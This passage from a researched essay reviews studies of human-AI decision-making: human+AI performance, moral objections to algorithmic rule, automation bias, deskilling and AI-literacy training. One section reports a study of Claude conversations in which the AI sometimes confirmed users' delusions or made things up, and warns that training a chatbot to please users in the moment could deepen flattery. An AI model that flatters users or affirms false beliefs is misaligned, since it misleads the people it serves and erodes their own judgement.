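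It mattered a great deal which of them was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

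Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, which would explain the bird results. People were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for telling when the AI was wrong. Their involvement lowered accuracy by four percentage points, the same drop as in the second row of the table on overriding.

Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI, using AI agents for most of the searching and data extraction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds almost the same pattern. People with AI do better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI again do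 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better (*g* = −0.35).

Only 54 of the experiments in the newer analysis measured how the AI performed alone, and they may not be typical. Leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the loss to −0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably out of date. Newer models might make the loss larger if it depends on how far the AI is ahead of the human.

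*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

More recent results are better for doctors with AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Access to AI improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the assistant and often left out good advice it had given them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored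 higher than either the doctors' plans or the assistant's.

This suggests that doctors know things the AI misses and would do best to add to its advice rather than remove parts of it. The scoring may exaggerate the benefit, though. It penalises a plan for anything missing but counts only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary test that wastes money may not lower the score. The AI systems were also not safe to follow directly. Depending on the system, their advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, mostly through omissions, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing.

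A clinic may still have good reason to give its staff AI support. In the primary-care study that found doctors disagreeing with each other, AI support reduced treatment errors by 12.7 per cent, according to physicians who reviewed the cases. That reduction matters to patients whether or not the AI alone would have done better.

Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person approve the machine's answer. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't establish causes. The officer who telephoned the claimant did a different part of the task by finding a fact that a better formula could then have weighed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions with checkable answers. Where the AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly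 made the results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

Someone who wants to keep people in charge of such decisions therefore can't argue from accuracy alone. The other reasons are moral and political, and one way to test them is to imagine a machine that predicts far better than any person and see which still apply.

### The target and the aim

An algorithm predicts whatever its makers had data on, which may not be what anyone cares about. If investigators looked for fraud mostly in poor districts, an algorithm trained on their old cases will flag mostly cases there too. Bail algorithms often predict arrests, so even a perfectly accurate one would predict wrongful arrests along with the rest.

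Defenders of algorithms can reply that this is a reason to pick a better target. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the algorithm's target is close to the law's aim. When the economists weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society, they got similar results. But few decisions are as narrow as bail. A sentencing judge also has to consider what the crime deserves, whether prison will deter others, and perhaps who will look after the defendant's children.

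The imagined machine doesn't remove this problem, because more accurate predictions don't correct a bad choice of what to predict. The lender in the previous section that predicted defaults best by causing them is an extreme case. A machine might one day weigh aims well too, but people would then have to ask who had authorised it to choose those aims.

### Reasons, and somebody to answer for them

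A prisoner refused parole can reasonably ask why. Many algorithms can't provide an intelligible answer, and a chatbot's explanation may not describe what led to its output. But people also invent reasons after the fact. Burgess's list of 21 factors was easier to inspect than a psychiatrist's opinion, and a much better machine might produce much better explanations. Opacity is therefore a reason to object to particular machines and to some experts.

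The complaint that group statistics are the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one person is harder to answer. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later replied to similar critics in medicine that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients. Hill seems right about prediction, but a man may be glad that his doctor chooses a drug because it worked for similar patients and still object to staying in prison because of what similar men did. Greater accuracy doesn't answer his objection, which applies equally to a human judge who reasons from the same statistics.

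Someone must also answer for a decision that goes wrong, and a machine can't apologise, lose its job or feel ashamed. The usual reply is that the institution can answer for it, as a hospital answers for a faulty scanner. This seems correct for many decisions, and an official who clicks "confirm" sixty times a day takes little responsibility for each decision anyway. However accurate the machine becomes, somebody must take responsibility for using it, but that doesn't require a person to decide every case.

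### Algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher raised a political objection to "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they bind can take part in the process and understand it, and he worries that algorithms may allow too little of either.

The argument resembles an old one against rule by experts. Suppose a committee of economists would set taxes better than a parliament does. Many people would still say the committee had no right to set them, because being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. On this view a better machine makes the problem worse, because fewer people can follow what it does and the temptation to give it more power grows.

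One reply is that citizens already accept many public decisions they can't follow, such as the approval of a vaccine, because they elect, and can vote out, the governments that appoint the regulators. A parliament could authorise an algorithm in the same way and withdraw the authority later. That is a good reply if the parliament can in fact withdraw it, but the benefits office could not. The objection is also weak outside public life, since a patient who asks a machine to read her scan has given it all the authority it needs.

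### Questions that people shouldn't put to a machine

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are things computers ought not to do.

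The book contains two versions of this claim. The first is that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make computers wise. That version would no longer hold if a sufficiently good machine existed. The second is that a computer should not replace a person where the task calls for respect, understanding or love. It would still hold for such a machine, because it applies whatever the computer is able to do.

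An objection that holds however accurate the machine is has to be defended task by task. If a machine therapist prevented more suicides than human therapists, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, and the patients might not share Weizenbaum's distaste for it. The objection seems stronger for juries, because part of what a defendant gets from a jury is a hearing from fellow citizens, which a machine can't provide however good its verdicts are.

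Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) tries to explain what machines lack by distinguishing "reckoning", calculating with representations of the world, from judgement, which also requires a commitment to getting the world itself right and a sense that something is at stake. Smith sees no sign that current methods will produce a machine that can judge, but doesn't claim that only humans ever could.

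People often fall short of this ideal too. A tired judge with forty cases to hear may be reckoning, and doing it badly. A defendant might sensibly prefer a machine that is usually right to a judge who is usually wrong, even if only the judge cares. Smith's distinction could be correct and still be a weak reason to reject a very accurate machine. The danger of a system that doesn't care is that it will do something absurd in an unusual case, and there is less to fear if it almost never does.

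### Losing the ability to judge

Aristotle called the ability to decide well in particular cases *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and thought people acquire it by practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) warned that machines could cause "moral deskilling" by taking over tasks through which people learn to act well, such as caring for the sick. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman apply this to AI in *AI and Phronesis* (2022). A manager who no longer chooses whom to hire gets less practice at judging people, and may become worse at it elsewhere. They also think exercising judgement is part of living a good human life, so its loss would matter even if the machine's decisions were fairer.

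Eisikovits and Feldman raise a strong objection to their own view, that the interests of people harmed by bad judgements should come first. If a machine would jail fewer harmless people, it is hard to justify keeping one of them in jail so that a judge can develop character through practice.

People could try to keep their skill at making decisions by practising where mistakes do no harm, as pilots do in simulators. Judges could decide old cases, or write down their own decisions before seeing the algorithm's and then follow the algorithm. It is uncertain whether this would work, since practice without consequences may teach people less.

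The worry that people will lose skill grows as machines improve, because people have less reason to decide for themselves. Each decision to follow the machine may be right, but together these decisions can leave a society with nobody able to judge whether the machine still works well or what goals it should be given. Experiments are needed to show how far skills actually decline, but the possibility is a reason to leave some decisions to people, even if they decide slightly less accurately.

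### A proof and a prison sentence

Almost none of these objections applies to checking formal proofs. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program can then check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every step does, the theorem follows from its assumptions, and nobody needs to trust the judgement of whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A reader would be foolish to override the checker on a hunch. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but they can do that without following the proof, which may run to thousands of pages.

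A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nothing can check a prison sentence in the same way. A court can find out whether a released prisoner reoffends, but not whether someone who stayed in prison would have, so it rarely learns that it locked up a harmless person. Even a perfect prediction of every prisoner's behaviour wouldn't show how many years a burglary deserves or when to be merciful. A state also punishes people in the name of its citizens, so it matters who decides on a sentence and whether they can justify it to the person being punished, while neither affects whether a theorem is true.

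Most decisions involve both questions of fact and value judgments. Whether a benefits claim is fraudulent is a question of fact, and a good algorithm may well estimate it better than an officer with sixty files to clear. But how many honest families the office should investigate to catch one fraud is a value judgment, which a more accurate score would not settle.

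## How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Even if an algorithm estimates fraud better than the officers do, it will sometimes be wrong. An office that leaves the final decision to a person hopes that person will notice. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been measuring how often people notice such mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, agreeing with the AI in 91 cases. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers the user accepts, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Under-reliance is the share of right answers the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent.

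Two other users could also agree with the AI 91 times and get very different results.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 5% | 81% |
| Second user | 80 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 0% | 89% |
| Third user | 71 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 11% | 71% |

The second and third users each reject nine answers, but the second rejects only wrong answers and the third only right ones, so the third does worse than the AI would have done alone. An office that recorded only how often its staff agreed with the software couldn't tell them apart.

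Agreement also depends on how often the AI is right. If the first user keeps accepting 95 per cent of right answers and 75 per cent of wrong ones, agreement is 85 per cent with an AI that is right half the time and 94 per cent with one that is right 95 per cent of the time. The difference between the two acceptance rates is a better measure of the user's judgement. It is 20 points for the first user, 45 for the second and minus 11 for the third, and would average zero for someone who clicked at random.

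These measures need an answer that a person can accept or reject. A programmer who asks an AI for a plan, uses half of it and rewrites the rest has done neither. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how many steps a job would have taken without the AI, *m*, and counts how many it took with the AI, *n*. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so a job that takes six steps instead of ten scores 0.4. The score measures how much work someone hands over, but not whether handing it over was a mistake.

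### Pilots and doctors

Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students in Skitka's flight simulator. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed that the engine was healthy. The pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

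In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them about software that advises doctors. Their pooled clinical results showed that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors without the software would get 30 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 38. Most of those 38 errors would have happened anyway, and software that was usually right could still improve decisions overall.

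Those studies mostly tested alarms and fairly simple programs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. One of its main examples is an experiment on company accounts of greenhouse-gas emissions.

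### Ten tables of emissions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

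Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those with the extra work rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The benefits manager's rule about written explanations also made rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it. But the participants with the extra work also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 for the others. Bengio and colleagues report the missed errors but not the overall accuracy, which makes the extra work look more harmful than it was.

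How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of garbled figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions to recognise. Someone who doesn't understand those rules will probably miss such an error with or without an AI. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results can't show how many of the mistakes the AI caused.

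### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave did include people who worked alone. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

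That figure is higher than the share of people whom the AI misled. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. Yet they got only about 14 more puzzles wrong than people without a chatbot, who solved 45.8 per cent. So in perhaps two-thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often by choosing the same tempting answer.

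The chatbot also helped people more when it was right than it hurt them when it was wrong. If it were right on half the puzzles and wrong on the other half, people using it would solve about 51 per cent, more than people who thought for themselves. Deferring to it was therefore not a bad strategy for these puzzles, even at that error rate.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent without it, and those who had seen more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. If the software makes a benefits officer confident, the officer has no reason to ring the claimant, as an unsure officer might.

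### Why people accept wrong answers

Saving effort is the best-supported explanation, because Beck and colleagues changed the effort at random and people's behaviour changed with it. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for people who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. The experiment can't separate the two effects, but the feedback may have mattered more, because a bonus without feedback made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' study. That was a weak test of the effect of money, though, since the bonus was only 75 pence and went only to the most accurate tenth of participants.

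High past accuracy gives people a good reason to stop checking. If an AI is right with probability *a*, a check costs *c* and always finds an error, and finding one saves *L*, then checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose that checking a claim takes an officer five minutes and a missed error takes three hours to put right. If the software is wrong once in 10 cases, a check saves 18 minutes on average and is worth making. If it is wrong once in 50, a check saves less than four minutes, and a sensible officer who counts only working time will skip it. That officer's over-reliance is then 100 per cent, although only 2 claims in 100 go wrong. The first user in the table above over-relied on the AI less but let through 15 errors in 100. So as a machine improves, over-reliance can rise while the harm from over-reliance falls. The calculation changes if it includes the harm that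 the three-hour delay does to a claimant who can't pay the rent.

Experiments have produced different results on how strongly people react to a machine's record. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Their bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But Beck and colleagues found no meaningful effect on how people treated later suggestions when they made the first three either all right or all wrong. One likely reason is that Anthis and colleagues gave people a summary of the tool's failures, while Beck's participants had to spot the errors for themselves.

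Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures make a tool seem less predictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Current AI systems often fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard, so a person who isn't alarmed by a simple mistake may have little idea where to expect the next one.

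The fluency of AI answers is a popular explanation for why people follow wrong ones, but it has less evidence behind it. Shaw and Nave suggest, plausibly, that people are especially likely to surrender their judgment when an AI answers smoothly and confidently. But every wrong answer in their experiments came with a confident explanation, so they couldn't compare these with hesitant or clumsy ones. An experimenter could test this fairly easily by giving the same wrong answers in different styles.

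The evidence on time pressure is mixed. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds for each puzzle, they solved fewer, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 per cent against 75). Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The one-hour group averaged 0.45 on the study's offloading score, compared with 0.31 for the four-hour group. The researchers used the experiment to test their score and assumed that time pressure increases reliance, so citing the result as evidence for that assumption is slightly circular. The two studies are compatible if people in a hurry give an AI more of their work but are no more likely to accept any one wrong answer.

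People who like AI are more likely to accept its mistakes. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants a week before the emissions task, and those with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more also followed its wrong answers more often. Neither team could assign attitudes at random, so something else, such as knowledge of the subject, may explain both the attitude and the mistakes. Suspicious people also had an advantage in the emissions task, because more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. They rejected more correct figures too, which would have lowered their accuracy much more if the AI had usually been right.

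The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility, where each person expects somebody else to catch the error. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Suppose one reviewer catches a quarter of an AI's errors. Two reviewers working independently should catch 44 per cent between them. But if each is half as likely to catch an error because the other is there, they catch only 23 per cent, slightly fewer than one reviewer alone. The crews' results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because two people may also miss the same error when it is hard to see.

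### Volunteers and professionals

Most of the people in these experiments had little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed tested novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that found it recruited people from an online marketplace, where workers earn more by finishing quickly.

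This suggests that careful professionals would follow a wrong machine less often than the laboratory figures indicate. But the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were careful professionals too. Expertise probably helps most when people have time to use it. An expert officer who has to clear sixty claims by the end of the day has much the same incentives as an online volunteer.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

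*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked at what people do with a chatbot when nobody has set them a task. The researchers used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

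Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people repeatedly asked the AI for the exact words of a romantic message and appeared to send what it wrote. A few came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

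These rates can't be compared with Shaw and Nave's 79.8 per cent, because that figure describes what people did after consulting an AI that was wrong, while the conversations include every use of the chatbot, from correcting a spreadsheet to planning a holiday. The ratings also mostly record the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. The researchers found signs that people had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted or that conflicted with their values in 0.018 per cent. They think both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

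Ordinary measures of over-reliance don't work well for personal decisions either. They count how often people accept a wrong answer, but a question like whether to leave a husband usually doesn't have a right answer, as a puzzle does. The researchers instead ask whether the choice reflects the person's own values, which is a better question but much harder to answer from a transcript.

Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. They may like flattery, or they may want someone else to decide for them. Either way, a company that trains its chatbot to please people in the moment could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to a change in the AI, the users or who leaves ratings.

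### Losing the skill

Over-reliance happens while a person is using a machine, while deskilling shows when the machine is gone, and either can occur without the other. Someone who follows a machine that is never wrong does not over-rely on it, but after ten years may be unable to do the task when it breaks down. A person can also accept a machine's wrong answer and still be able to work out the right one alone.

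The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate in examinations they did without the AI was 22.4 per cent. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues incorrectly call it 6 per cent.

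A fall of that size would matter a great deal to patients. But the study compares two periods, and something other than the AI may have changed between them, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. A detection rate also cannot show whether doctors lost skill or just attention. A doctor used to a machine that highlights growths may look less carefully when it is off, and might recover within a week of working without it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for some months, then follow both groups after switching it off.

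Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used random assignment, but their experiments lasted minutes instead of months. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some people had an AI that would supply the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it, and skipped almost twice as many.

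Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that comparison. They excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI, while similar participants in the AI group passed with its help. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping could have been chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain this.

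People who had worked through the earlier problems themselves were probably better warmed up for the last three, and some of those who had just lost their chatbot probably didn't bother to try. Participants were paid whether or not their answers were right. These explanations are more plausible than adults losing their knowledge of fractions after a quarter of an hour with a chatbot. The experiment shows that using AI can immediately worsen unaided work, but it can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with years of use.

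Deskilling also includes never acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

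The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Among those with it, the four who had the AI write everything finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups were tiny and chose their own methods, so their scores only hint at how to learn with AI. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the slower learners would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

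Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when programming with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often to find faults, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported almost no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. These are self-reports, but they suggest that AI reduces some kinds of practice much more than others.

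Some lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a traveller who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. But programmers need to be able to find errors in code to check what the AI has written, so losing that skill would lead to more over-reliance later.

### Rejecting answers that are right

People also ignore machines they ought to follow. In forecasting experiments reported in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". Participants seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

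Other researchers soon found the opposite. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues asked people to make an estimate, showed them some advice, and let them revise it. They measured the influence of the advice as

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a score of one half. People generally moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which the researchers called "algorithm appreciation". People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

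The two findings can be reconciled. Many people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see one fail. The falling bids in the diagram experiment also show this. Whether people end up relying too much or too little depends on how good the machine is. Participants who had watched the diagram tool succeed nine times out of ten bid 27 cents for a chance to use it, which would have been worth 45 cents if they did equally well with it. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some caution was reasonable, but probably not that much.

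One of the figures that Beck and colleagues' supposed AI had taken from a table was correct, but seeing why required knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants recognised that it was right, and the rest rejected it. The bail judges and doctors in the previous section made the same kind of mistake when they overruled accurate predictions or left good advice out of a treatment plan.

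As machines improve, people may come to reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 79.8 per cent of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3 per cent of its right ones. If people treated an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time in the same way, then in 1,000 cases they would accept about 40 wrong answers and reject about 69 right ones. At these rates, rejecting right answers becomes the more common mistake once the AI is right more than about 92 per cent of the time.

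People would probably reject fewer answers from a machine that good. Wrongly rejecting an answer and wrongly accepting one may not be equally serious, though. An officer who wrongly rejects a low fraud score may only waste an afternoon, while one who wrongly accepts a high score may leave a family without money for food. But an office that taught its staff only to be more suspicious could easily make its decisions worse.

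## Whether education reduces uncritical reliance

A common remedy for over-reliance is a course in AI literacy, meaning a person's knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. The course is useful only if it makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

### Three things a course could change

Suppose a benefits officer has to confirm 60 fraud scores in a day. Six of them are wrong, and there is time to check 12 files properly. When the officer checks a file with a wrong score, there is a 50 per cent chance of spotting the mistake. If the officer picks files at random, the average number of errors caught in a day is

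12 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Education could change each of these numbers:

- **Habits of checking** affect the 12. An officer who confirms every score without opening a file catches nothing.
- **Knowledge about AI** affects the 0.1. If the officer knows that the software does badly with people who move house often, and 30 per cent of their scores are wrong, checking their files first catches 1.8 errors.
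- **Competence in the subject** affects the 0.5. An officer who knows the benefits rules well enough to spot nine mistakes in ten catches 1.08 errors even when choosing files at random.

An officer with both kinds of knowledge catches 3.24 of the six errors. But the numbers are multiplied together, so improving one achieves little if another is close to zero.

### Reading about how AI works

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils in Estonia to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT, and four of the suggestions were wrong.

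| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Longer text | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the difference in right answers rejected was statistically significant. Pupils accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 25 percentage points with the brief introduction, but by only 14 with the longer text. If pupils behaved the same way with a chatbot that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, those given the longer text would accept about 7 fewer wrong answers and reject about 160 more right ones than those given the brief introduction.

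The trial had too few pupils to rule out a large benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points in over-reliance to a rise of about 13. The text may also have been poor, since pupils who read it didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others did. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance. One of those texts warned people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. Knowing this is probably more useful than knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word, because it helps people see where to look for mistakes.

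Training can also make people rely on AI more. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70 per cent of those with AI and about 60 per cent of those who had both AI and brief training in writing prompts. GPT-4 is long out of date, but many courses for office workers still concentrate on prompts, and learning to get more out of a tool may lead people to expect too much of it.

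### Practising on bad answers

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why chatbots make mistakes. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 52 per cent of these poor prompts, compared with 67 per cent for the other pupils, and both groups were about equally willing to accept good ones. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per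 cent for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3 for the others.

This is more encouraging than the Estonian result, but the evidence is weaker in some ways. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. A vague answer to a poor prompt is also probably easier to notice than a confident mistake. Two days is a short time, and nobody knows whether the pupils were still asking follow-up questions a month later.

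The pupils also filled in questionnaires about their understanding of AI and their attitudes to it. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the problems (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). So an employer who asks staff after a course whether they feel better informed may learn very little about how they will behave.

Doctors have had much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who got error-free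 advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered the average score by about 23 points in the cases where they appeared. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the bad advice, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, cues during the task about the advice's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*), so training had left room for improvement.

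Trained doctors can also gain a lot from AI. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a trial in which 58 physicians with the same amount of training scored 71 per cent with GPT-4o and 43 per cent with ordinary online resources. In the American trial described earlier, access to a language model raised doctors' scores by only two points. Training may explain the difference, but the Pakistani doctors also had more room to improve, and the cases were different.

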